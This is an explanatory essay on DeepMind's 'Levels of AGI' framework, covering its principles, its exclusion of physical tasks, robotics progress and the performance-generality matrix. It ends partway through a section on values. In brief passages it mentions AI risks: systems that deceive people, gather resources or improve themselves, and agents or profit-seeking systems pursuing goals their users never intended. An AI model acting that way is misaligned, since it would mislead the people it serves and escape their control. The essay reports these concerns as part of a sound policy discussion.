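# Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper and its exclusion of physical tasks

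## The 2023 paper and its six principles for defining AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most tasks at least as well as a person can. Computer scientists adopted the term in the early 2000s, partly out of frustration with a field that had turned to programs built for a single job, such as playing chess. Companies now use it in their mission statements and governments in their strategies, but people who use the term disagree about what it means. Some mean a machine that could do nearly any paid job. Others mean a program that reasons and learns as well as a person does, whether or not it can also do physical tasks. A few commentators have argued that chatbots had already reached AGI by 2023.

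In November 2023, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a way to settle what AGI means, or at least to make disagreements about it easier to see. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) guessed that 100 AI experts would give 100 related but different definitions. They saw this as a problem because people use the term to set goals, make predictions and describe risks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes its mission as making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity. People make predictions about AGI, including how it will affect jobs and military power. Some researchers use the term to mark the point at which AI becomes extremely dangerous, because a system might deceive people, gather resources or improve itself. If one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2060, they may disagree about the pace of progress, or they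 may simply be using different definitions.

The confusion matters outside research too. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, pointed out that large companies and governments were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would entail. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that nobody could write a regulation to fit all the definitions in use. The DeepMind authors wanted shared, measurable terms so that researchers could compare models and regulators could have clear criteria. Clark (2023), who had needed to define AGI at the start of one policy project after another, welcomed the result in the AI newsletter *Import AI 348* as a definition that was at last "falsifiable and useful".

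The authors posted the preprint in November 2023 and revised it for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). That version, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, *Position* (2024), appeared in the conference proceedings in July 2024 as a position paper, which argues for a view and need not report experiments. In September 2025 they revised the preprint again and renamed the second-highest level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". The six principles stayed nearly the same throughout. The most notable change was to the title of the third, which was "Focus on Cognitive and Metacognitive Tasks" in the early preprint and had gained the words "but not Physical" by 2024.

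### Nine earlier definitions

The authors developed their principles by reviewing nine well-known accounts of AGI, or of something close to it, and identifying what was worth keeping in each.

"Levels of AGI" begins with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a person exchanges text with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. The paper rejects the game as a test of AGI because in practice it tends to show how easy people are to fool, and modern language models (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text) already pass some versions. But it keeps Turing's idea that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and that the second is much easier to answer.

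The 2023 paper wants AGI defined by capabilities, which rules out the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI". Searle used the phrase in 1980 for the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Morris and colleagues set this aside as impractical, since scientists have no agreed way to determine whether a machine is conscious. They also objected to Mark Gubrud's definition of "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper warning of new arms races. Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed", and they objected that today's language models do well without learning as humans do. This seems a little harsh, since Gubrud went on to say that such systems need not copy the brain at all. The rest of Gubrud's definition is about capabilities, since it requires systems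 to be usable wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need human intelligence.

The definition closest to the paper's own comes from Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term. They described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls asking friends for a book title in about 2002 and getting "Artificial General Intelligence" from Legg. Neither knew at the time that Gubrud had already used the term. Legg later co-founded DeepMind and is one of the eight authors of the 2023 paper, so he helped review his own definition. He and his coauthors still criticized it for leaving open which tasks count and which people the machine has to match.

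"Levels of AGI" draws on two other definitions for the idea that an AGI must be able to learn. Murray Shanahan, in a 2015 book, described AGI as AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human, without specializing in any of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, asked for intelligence that is flexible and general, and as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Marcus also proposed five tasks, which Fortune (2022) reprinted: following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. "Levels of AGI" approves of pairing a definition with a test, but doubts that this test is enough, because a system might pass all five tasks and still fall short of AGI. The paper also notes that the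 kitchen task requires a robot, which most of the definitions it reviews do not.

Two more definitions use economic measures. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". "Levels of AGI" approves of this definition because it ignores how a system works and offers something to measure. It also raises the concern that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price, and that a system earns money only once somebody puts it to use. (OpenAI's more recent statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), mentions AGI twice and does not define it.) Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1,000,000. "Levels of AGI" keeps his emphasis on long, complicated tasks in the real world but rejects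 profit as the sole target, because it is narrow and because a system that pursues only profit might do so in ways its owners never intended.

The last of the nine is a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss almost anything, work in many languages and learn new tasks from a few examples. "Levels of AGI" agrees that breadth is essential but does not consider it sufficient, because a model that can attempt any mathematics problem but often gets the answer wrong is not yet good enough at mathematics.

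"Levels of AGI" examines only nine examples, chosen for their prominence. Its claims about "most definitions" describe this selection, not the opinion of the field. The principles therefore have to be judged by the reasons given for them.

### The six principles

The first principle is to define AGI by its capabilities rather than its processes. An AGI need not think as people do, be conscious, or have feelings. The reason is largely practical. A researcher can check whether a program has translated a contract correctly, but has no accepted method for checking whether the program was aware of doing it. Morris told Scientific American that there were important scientific questions about how these systems produce their outputs, and that the authors had wanted to "acknowledge the practicality of what's happening". The authors also allowed that future definitions may include measures of process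 if interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside neural networks, makes enough progress.

In the same article, Melanie Mitchell raised a difficulty for this principle. A model can score well on the bar exam or the SAT because its training data contained very similar questions, and the score is then weak evidence of what it could do elsewhere. I think this is mostly a problem with exams, and that testers interested in flexible learning should use new tasks. But to know that a task is new to a system, they have to know what it trained on, which is part of how it acquired its abilities. This makes process harder to leave out of the tests than out of the definition.

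The second principle is to consider generality and performance together. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and performance is how well it does them compared with people. "Levels of AGI" argues that either one alone gives absurd results. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, beats the world's best scientists at that one task but can do nothing else, while a chatbot might attempt everything and do most of it badly. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that abilities can conflict. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly, and partly for that reason they plan poorly. Her argument would count heavily against a definition that assumed a single faculty of intelligence, but "Levels of AGI" treats generality only as the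 number of different tasks a system does well enough. Goertzel similarly grants that no real system will ever be totally general but holds that some are more general than others.

The third principle is to focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones. "Levels of AGI" defines a cognitive task as any non-physical task, so a system doesn't need a robot body to qualify as AGI. The paper acknowledges that physical skills would make a system more general.

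Metacognition is roughly thinking about one's own thinking, and metacognitive tasks draw on a system's grasp of its own abilities. Morris and colleagues give three examples. The first is learning new skills, which includes choosing a sensible way to learn them. The second is knowing when to ask for help, which requires good calibration, meaning that the system can predict how well it will do at a task and judge afterwards how well it did. The third is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want, which some psychologists would classify as social cognition instead.

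"Levels of AGI" calls metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality. The argument is strong for learning, because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every use people will find for it, and a system that cannot learn will eventually meet a task it cannot do. Asking for help and understanding users mainly help a system do what people want, which makes these abilities desirable in an AGI more than necessary for generality. The requirement also seems tentative, since the paper, in its discussion of testing, lists as an open question whether a system must always pass certain tasks, such as metacognitive ones, to reach a given level of generality.

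Fourth, "Levels of AGI" focuses on potential rather than deployment, so a system that has shown it can do the required tasks is an AGI even if nobody has released it. In the paper's example, a definition that requires AI to have replaced a certain share of workers depends on laws, public attitudes and safety decisions that have little to do with the technology. Defining AGI by whether it could replace those workers avoids this problem. It is also safer, because testers can examine a dangerous ability in a sealed-off environment without releasing the system.

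The fifth principle is ecological validity, the degree to which a test resembles real tasks that people value. The paper includes social and artistic value as well as economic value. It warns that researchers may choose tests because a computer can score them easily, and so miss the skills people care about. It gives the example of deciding whether a self-driving car is safe enough. Comparing the car with a driver who has the usual electronic assistance is more informative than comparing it with one who has no modern safety aids, because hardly anyone faces the second choice.

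This principle is in some tension with the previous one. The authors rate DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, above most people at drawing, but add that it may do worse in practice because most users cannot write the instructions that bring out its best work. They want tests to approximate this everyday performance, which means that a system's rating can depend on its interface even before anyone deploys it widely.

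*Levels of AGI* does not provide a test for AGI. Scientific American noted that the paper doesn't specify which tasks a system must perform to count as general, or how many, and Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research". A later DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), treats the 2023 levels as a first step and proposes a list of human cognitive abilities to measure.

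The sixth principle is to define a path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. "Levels of AGI" takes as its model the scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from Level 0, where the human does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At Level 4 it needs no driver under set conditions, such as within one city. With this scale, a regulator can write a rule for Level 4 cars without first settling what "self-driving" means, and an engineer can report progress without claiming to have finished. The paper proposes levels of AGI in the hope that they will be useful in the same way, with each level tied to its own tests, risks and changes in how people work with AI.

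A scale can also accommodate rival definitions of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim about the chatbots of 2023 fits the paper's Emerging AGI level, while the definitions of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman are closer to the next level, Competent AGI, and OpenAI's is higher still. People who seemed to disagree about whether AGI had arrived can then agree about what a machine can do and differ only over which level to call AGI. Legg still used the idea in the 2025 podcast episode *The arrival of AGI*, where he described stages running from "minimal AGI" to "full AGI".

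The comparison with cars is only a loose one, however. SAE's levels describe how the car and the driver divide the work, so a car can rank high and still drive badly, whereas the levels of AGI describe how well a system performs and on how many tasks. Morris and colleagues have a separate scale of autonomy that is closer to SAE's, running from a human doing everything to an AI acting as an independent agent. They keep the two scales apart because a more capable system makes greater autonomy possible without making it desirable. They point out that a learner will still need an ordinary car to practice in even when fully self-driving cars are common.

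## Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen: should AGI require physical tasks?

In 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029, and Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that he was wrong. Marcus set out the terms as five predictions in an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. One was that no AI in 2029 would be able to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The other four concerned films, novels, computer code and mathematical proofs, which a program can handle without a body.

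Even so, the bet doesn't make cooking compulsory. Musk would win if a single system managed any three of the five tasks, so a program could win it without going near a stove. The version in Fortune was just as lenient and asked only for "some" of them. Marcus also reported that Shane Legg was happy with the definition behind the bet, which mentions flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability but not bodies. (A week later Musk had not replied, and the stake had risen to $500,000.)

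Marcus took the kitchen example from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Charcoal Design's 2007 blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* quotes Wozniak telling a Brazilian magazine that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". He reasoned that people spend 10 or 20 years learning everything that goes into it, including how to get into a house, find the kitchen and recognize what might be a coffee machine.

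AI researchers then turned the prediction into a test. The Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* describes one version, in which the robot starts outside the front door and has to ring or knock. It calls the task a "pons asinorum for embodied AGI", meaning a first serious hurdle for a machine with a body. Ben Goertzel and colleagues proposed a similar test in 2012. *What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes their version, in which the robot must go into an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in the cabinet. Wozniak later softened his position and, according to Assembly Magazine, challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his own house.

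MIRI commented that if a robot could pass the coffee test, perhaps we should consider it generally intelligent. That makes passing good evidence of general intelligence, but it doesn't mean that AGI must be able to make coffee. It leaves open how to judge a system that can't pass because it has no arms.

A kitchen also tests several abilities at once. The Charcoal Design post argued against Wozniak that people spend most of those 10 or 20 years learning to move, and that somebody who can already walk finds the kitchen in a strange house in seconds. Marcus instead stressed that every home is different and has its own dangers, so he thought a household robot would need far more intelligence than a self-driving car. Much of that intelligence could be tested without a robot, by having an AI watch through a phone camera and tell a person what to do.

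Even pouring coffee takes some judgment. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports how well a model for robots identifies the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee into a cup. The model was 91.3% accurate, with an average error of 0.96 seconds, which could still be enough to overfill the cup. The DeepMind paper uses "cognitive" to mean "non-physical", so by its definition deciding when to stop is a cognitive task and only tilting the pot is a physical one. Leaving out physical tasks therefore removes less of the kitchen test than it seems to.

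### The argument in the third principle

Morris and colleagues note that Marcus's kitchen task requires a robot, and they explain in a single paragraph why they don't require one for AGI. They write that people disagree about whether AGI needs a robotic body, that most definitions focus on non-physical tasks, and that AI's physical abilities seem to lag behind its other abilities despite recent advances in robotics. They allow that a system may need a body to learn enough about the world to do some cognitive tasks, or that a body may be one way to learn it. They conclude that physical ability makes a system more general but "should not be considered a necessary prerequisite to achieving AGI".

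"Levels of AGI" has kept the same paragraph on physical tasks since the first preprint, although a later version added "but not Physical" to its heading. The paper's discussion of testing still uses the old, shorter heading. The change seems to have made the paper's position easier to notice without altering it.

"Levels of AGI" rejects the claim that a system must perform physical tasks to count as AGI, but leaves open whether a system must learn through a body to acquire some cognitive abilities. These two claims are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot works in kitchens for ten years, and engineers then copy its software onto a desktop computer. The computer can't cook, so it would fail a physical-task requirement, although it learned what it knows through a body. A program that learned only from text and pictures, and then cooked dinner the first time someone connected it to a robot, would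 meet that requirement but cast some doubt on the second claim.

The reasons given in "Levels of AGI" don't establish its conclusion that physical ability is "not a prerequisite" for AGI. Common usage is only a modest reason to define a word a certain way, especially in a paper written out of dissatisfaction with common usage. The lag in robotics affects when a machine might pass a physical test, not whether it should have to. The possibility that some systems need bodies to learn is neutral. The remark that physical ability adds generality counts slightly against the conclusion, since generality is one of the two things the paper aims to measure. The argument needs the further premise that a wide enough range of cognitive tasks makes a system general enough to be called AGI.

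Morris and colleagues also write that a tester can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Most adults can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so if physical tasks counted, every chatbot would fail, however good it was at everything else. Morris and colleagues expect the pass mark to be a little below 100%, but physical tasks make up too much of what people do for that allowance to cover them.

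### Do most definitions leave out the body?

Of the nine definitions in the paper, only Legg and Goertzel's is explicitly limited to cognitive tasks. Several others need no robot in practice, such as Turing's, which relies on an exchange of text messages. But some don't mention bodies at all, which doesn't rule out physical tasks. Murray Shanahan's definition, for example, makes no exception for manual tasks.

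Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition is harder to reconcile with the claim in "Levels of AGI", because it covers "industrial or military operations". An army needs intelligence both to plan supply routes and to repair a truck at the roadside. Perhaps Gubrud meant only that the AI would do the thinking while people or simpler machines did the physical work, but his definition doesn't include that limit.

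OpenAI's definition raises the same question, because much "economically valuable work" consists of nursing, building, cleaning and cooking. Whether a machine with no body could outperform people at *most* of it depends on whether you count jobs, hours or wages. Morris and colleagues addressed the problem in a footnote, where they noted that OpenAI had shut down its robotics research division in 2021 and took this to suggest that the company did not mean to include robotics.

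That is weak evidence, because a company can close a division whose research is slow or expensive without changing what it meant by a charter it wrote three years earlier. OpenAI was also hiring for a new robotics team by 2024, which does not suggest that its definition of AGI had changed back.

Older accounts of human-level AI outside the nine definitions often explicitly included physical tasks. According to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight." In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with one based on the jobs that people hold. The Foresight Institute, in describing *robo habilis*, treats the coffee test as a special case of Nilsson's idea. The first premise is therefore right if it means that most well-known definitions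 don't require a robot, but doubtful if it means that most of them deliberately exclude physical tasks.

### How far robots lag in late 2026

When the paper came out, most people would have agreed that robots were behind, but they had improved a lot by late 2026. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes Gemini Robotics 2, a family of Google DeepMind models that can move a humanoid's whole body, including its fingers, and adapt to a new machine within hours.

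General-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, are also getting better at controlling robots, but their success depends heavily on how much of the control they handle themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. They could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller, which is software already trained to turn simple commands into movement. Scores from this kind of setup therefore partly measure the quality of the controller.

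Household chores show how uneven the progress is. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collected Google DeepMind's own figures for Gemini Robotics 2:

| Task for a humanoid robot | Reported success |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
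| Tying a trash bag | 44% |
| Ziplock bag task | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Dustpan task | 32% |

The robot used different hands for the picking tasks than for the rest, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, a robot that can take a bulb out nine times in ten and put one in about a third of the time isn't ready to work in a home unsupervised. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called the robots "slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks".

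Some experts have nevertheless been too pessimistic. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of household challenges, who admitted he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but the robotics company Physical Intelligence managed both without one. He also explained that engineers train a model on recordings of a person operating the robot by remote control through the same task hundreds of times, whereas someone who walks into an unfamiliar kitchen has no chance to rehearse.

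The second premise therefore still holds for unfamiliar homes and delicate handwork, though this is less obvious for a task that engineers have trained a robot to do. AI's other abilities have also improved greatly, so better robots alone don't show that the gap has narrowed. If the exclusion rested on this premise, it would lose its justification once robots caught up, and the definition of AGI would have to change just as machines became able to meet the stricter version.

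### Did the definition shrink to fit the technology?

Melanie Mitchell's history of the term strengthens this worry. She told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer connected to the internet. The magazine links this to Moravec's paradox, the 1988 observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines. Folding laundry, for example, is harder to automate than advanced mathematics.

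If Mitchell is right, researchers dropped the part of human ability that they couldn't reproduce and kept the name. The second premise of "Levels of AGI" looks like a small example of this, since it mentions that robots are behind before concluding that AGI doesn't need them. By that reasoning, "Levels of AGI" could also have dropped mathematics. In 2023 it rated chatbots at the lowest level of AI performance in mathematics, but it still included mathematics among the abilities that a test of AGI should measure.

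DeepMind could reply that a definition with a disreputable history can still be useful. It could also delete the sentence about robots lagging, which does little to support the paper's conclusion. The definition has remained in use even as robots have partly caught up. The June 2026 report *From AGI to ASI* still uses "AGI" to mean the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and cites the DeepMind levels for it. But this shows only that the convention has lasted. The same report describes an older measure of intelligence by Legg and Marcus Hutter, an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, which doesn't exempt physical ones.

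A better defense of excluding physical tasks is a comparison with people. Someone with severe paralysis may be unable to lift a cup, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Morris and colleagues come close to this argument when they say that individual humans "lack consistent performance across all possible tasks, but are generally intelligent". The comparison supplies much of the missing premise, because we already call people generally intelligent based on what they can understand, learn and plan.

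The comparison with a paralyzed person has limits. A paralyzed person can still direct a helper around an unfamiliar kitchen, and an AI that couldn't do this would be failing at a cognitive task. The comparison is also about intelligence, whereas the paper's broad sense of AGI is about doing most tasks as well as people do. Someone could accept that a machine without a body is as intelligent as anyone and still find it odd to say that it can do most of what people do.

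Whether AGI should require physical tasks depends on what the term is for. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of AGI definitions, describes the DeepMind paper as "purportedly deflationary", meaning that it presents its definition as a shared vocabulary and not as a theory of what intelligence is. A shared vocabulary needs only to be useful, but the paper mentions several uses, and they favor different definitions. Someone worried that an AI might deceive people, gather resources or improve itself has good reason to ignore physical tasks, because a system can do all of these without a body. Regulators who waited until it could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen might act too late. Someone forecasting unemployment needs a separate measure of physical ability, whatever we decide to call AGI, because a machine could qualify as AGI and still be unable to do much of the work of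 plumbers and nurses.

Another, practical reason to keep the two measures apart is that an AI's physical ability may depend on its robot. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, argues that AI agents may soon be able to use any robot as a tool, much as they already use software. According to the essay, they are slow to issue commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems. If the essay is right, an AI's physical ability will depend heavily on which robot it is connected to, and the same model could fail the coffee test with one robot and pass it with a better one. It would be strange to say that the change of robot made the model an AGI. A critic could still fairly ask the testers to give the model a good robot and see whether it passes.

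### Learning through a body

Other critics think AI needs a body in order to learn. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, which appeared at the same conference as the DeepMind paper, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argued that making language models bigger would not lead to AGI. Such models learn from a fixed collection of data that engineers have prepared, while an embodied agent acts, observes what happens and adjusts. Paolo and colleagues think this is how a system comes to understand causes and learns what objects allow it to do (that a handle is for pulling, for instance). They also argue that such an agent would learn to care whether its beliefs are true, because false ones would get it into trouble.

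The most vivid evidence Paolo and colleagues cite is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Two kittens received the same visual input from a carousel, but only one controlled its movement. That kitten developed normal vision, and the passive one did not. Paolo and colleagues add that every intelligence we know of has a body. These points make embodiment a plausible route to intelligence for animals, but they don't show that it is the only route for machines, which already acquire many abilities in ways no animal could, such as by reading more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes.

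The proposal also conflicts less with the third principle than its title suggests, because Paolo and colleagues use "embodied" very broadly. For them, anything that can sense its surroundings, act on them, learn and adapt counts as embodied. Their example is an intelligent router that learns to manage traffic in a telecommunications network, though it can't do physical tasks such as making coffee. They even consider the systems that choose posts for social media users closer to embodiment than language models, because those systems learn almost entirely from interacting with people. Paolo and colleagues want continual learning through interaction, and Morris and colleagues already call the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality.

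Morris and colleagues can therefore accept most of this without changing their position. They write that a body may turn out to be critical to some paths toward AGI, and their first principle is that how a system acquired its abilities doesn't matter. If Paolo and colleagues are right, systems that never interact with the world will keep failing at certain cognitive tasks, which a good enough set of cognitive tests will detect. One task that could serve as a test comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who imagines asking an AI to plan a dialysis ward, including the layout, the machines, the staff and their skills, and what the ward will be like for patients. The AI doesn't need a body to write the plan, but it does need to know a great deal about how people and equipment behave in a room. If it has to spend some years in a robot to learn this, that time is part of its training and doesn't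 make the finished plan any worse.

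## Rating ChatGPT: how the matrix of performance and generality works

Having left out physical tasks, Morris and colleagues still needed a way to grade AI systems on everything else. They use a matrix with six rows for performance and two columns for generality. The narrow column is for systems that do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. The general column is for systems that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. This version gives one of the authors' examples for each cell they filled:

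| Level | Performance required | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker | Not yet achieved |
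| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the chess computer | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | Not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

Level 4 was "Virtuoso" until the 2025 revision, and Scientific American describes the levels under the old name.

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English, and one that translates Welsh would be compared with people who know Welsh. This makes Competent AGI harder to reach than it sounds. Hardly anyone would qualify, because they would have to match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting, the median programmer at programming, and so on through most cognitive tasks.

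"Levels of AGI" doesn't always follow its own rules. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so it would belong at Level 5 if only results counted, but the paper puts it at Level 0 because it isn't AI. That is a judgment about how the software works, which the paper's first principle excludes. The paper also rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people can. The Expert level requires beating 90% of people who know how to draw, so this reason doesn't support the rating, though the rating may be right.

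### ChatGPT and AlphaFold in 2023

A system's overall rating depends on the level it reaches at most tasks, so a few outstanding skills don't raise it. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals, such as Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2, were Competent at some tasks, including short essays and simple coding. At most others, including mathematics and getting facts right, they were only Emerging. The authors therefore rated them Emerging AGI until they became Competent at a broader set of tasks. (The best language models also appear in the narrow column, as Competent, for essays and coding alone.)

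The authors call the placement of their examples approximate, and they cite no test scores for ChatGPT's level at each task. They also don't say how well it did at metacognitive tasks, although the general column includes them.

AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins but does nothing else, so it isn't an AGI at any level. ChatGPT is four performance levels lower but still counts as an early form of AGI. Ranking the two programs on a single scale would require deciding how much breadth is worth in terms of skill, but the matrix rates breadth and skill separately.

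An overall rating doesn't show how a model's performance varies across tasks. Morris and colleagues recommend that developers publish a model's mixture of levels in its documentation, so that users know where it is weak. The order in which a system acquires its skills may also matter for safety. Their example is a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning.

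### How many tasks are enough?

Ratings in the general column are hard to check because "Levels of AGI" doesn't include a test. It says that designing one is too complex for a single paper and should involve people from many organizations and disciplines. It does describe what the test should cover, including language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity. Some tasks would be open-ended, and people might have to judge the results. Testers would also keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might be able to do.

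The paper isn't consistent about how many of these tasks a system must pass. To be a Competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks". In the discussion of testing, a system that passes "the majority" of the test at some level can be assumed to have that level of generality. A few lines later the authors decline to set a pass mark but expect it to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. They may have used "majority" loosely, since 51% is a majority but not a very high percentage.

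"Levels of AGI" adds to the confusion by letting testers disqualify a system if they find ordinary tasks it can't do. A system could therefore pass 95% of the test and still be open to challenge. The paper's answer is that some failures are too specialized or unusual to matter in practice.

The pass mark affects whether excluding physical tasks changes a system's rating. Suppose a system passes 17 of 20 cognitive tasks, or 85%. If the testers add five physical tasks and the system fails them all, its score drops to 17 of 25, or 68%. With a pass mark of 80%, the system qualifies only if the testers leave out the physical tasks. With a simple majority, it qualifies either way. The testers would have to add 14 physical tasks to deny it a majority, since 17 of 34 is exactly half.

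The result also depends on how the testers divide the work into tasks. If they count cooking dinner as one task, the system passes 17 of 21, or 81%, and qualifies even under the stricter rule. If they count chopping, frying, serving, washing up and putting away the dishes separately, it drops back to 68% and fails. Cognitive tasks raise the same problem, because a test with ten programming tasks and one about understanding people would favor a good programmer. A pass mark therefore means little unless the testers also decide what counts as one task and how much each task is worth.

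In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Helen Toner writes that definitions of AGI differ on both choices: whether the term covers all tasks or only cognitive ones, and whether a system must do most or all of them. She writes that it once seemed possible that these differences wouldn't matter much in practice, if AI improved smoothly from the level of a preschooler to that of someone with a PhD. When progress is uneven, a system can meet one definition long before it meets another.

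### Where would a household robot go?

Morris and colleagues accept that physical ability makes a system more general, but the matrix's general column counts only non-physical tasks. A system on a laptop and one in a robot would therefore get the same rating if their cognitive skills were identical, even if the robot could also cook, clean and change a tire, which would make it more general by the paper's definition.

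This isn't quite a contradiction if the general column is a kind of pass mark. Two people can get the same driver's license even if one can also ride a motorcycle, and the robot's extra skills could similarly go unrecorded. But a robot that is good at hundreds of household chores and bad at everything else is still hard to place. It can't go in the general column because it lacks the non-physical skills, and it doesn't fit easily in the narrow column because so many chores are hardly a clearly scoped set of tasks.

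"Levels of AGI" doesn't discuss a robot like this. It does suggest that a self-driving car able to drive anywhere would be a Level 4 or 5 narrow AI. That seems fair, since driving is a fairly well-defined job, but it doesn't settle how to rate the robot, which is a harder case.

More columns would help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that generality is a matter of degree and propose five grades:

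| Grade | What the system can do | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | A Waymo self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several different domains | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| G.4 | Tasks in most human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

The 2023 matrix would put AlphaGo and the Waymo car in the same column, although driving involves a greater variety of tasks than playing Go. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade a system's "efficacy", or how much it can affect its surroundings, on a separate scale from 0 to 5. The Waymo car gets a 4 because it acts directly on the physical world. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 2 because it can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. The efficacy scale accounts for physical ability separately from generality, although the top two grades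 of generality still refer only to cognitive tasks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality loses the comparison with skilled people. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a G.3 for completing tasks in several domains, but the grade doesn't show whether it does them like a beginner or like a professional. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare the two schemes and describe Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's as a critique of the narrow/general division. Morris and colleagues do seem to have had degrees of generality in mind, since they ask what proportion of tasks a system must master to reach "a given level of generality", but their matrix has only two columns. A tester could combine the schemes by keeping the performance rows from the 2023 matrix and replacing its two columns with five.

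### Autonomy

Morris and colleagues' separate scale of autonomy runs from a person doing everything (Level 0) to a fully autonomous agent (Level 5). At the four levels in between, the AI is a tool that fixes grammar, a consultant that summarizes documents on request, a collaborator such as a chess training partner, and an expert that leads the work while people guide it. Morris and colleagues thought that Emerging AGI would probably be good enough for a consultant and Competent AGI for a collaborator, but that a fully autonomous agent would probably have to wait for Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. The risks change as autonomy increases, from people losing skills because they rely on a tool to an agent pursuing goals its users never intended. Lassiter and Bent also describe a 2025 scheme by Feng and colleagues, which grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer, and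 treats it as a design choice independent of capability. Under that scheme, a developer could let an Emerging AGI run unsupervised, though doing so might be unwise.

### Whose values does the matrix reflect?

Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that the paper brought needed clarity, because too many people used the term AGI without thinking about what they meant. Other critics wanted the authors to be clearer about their values.

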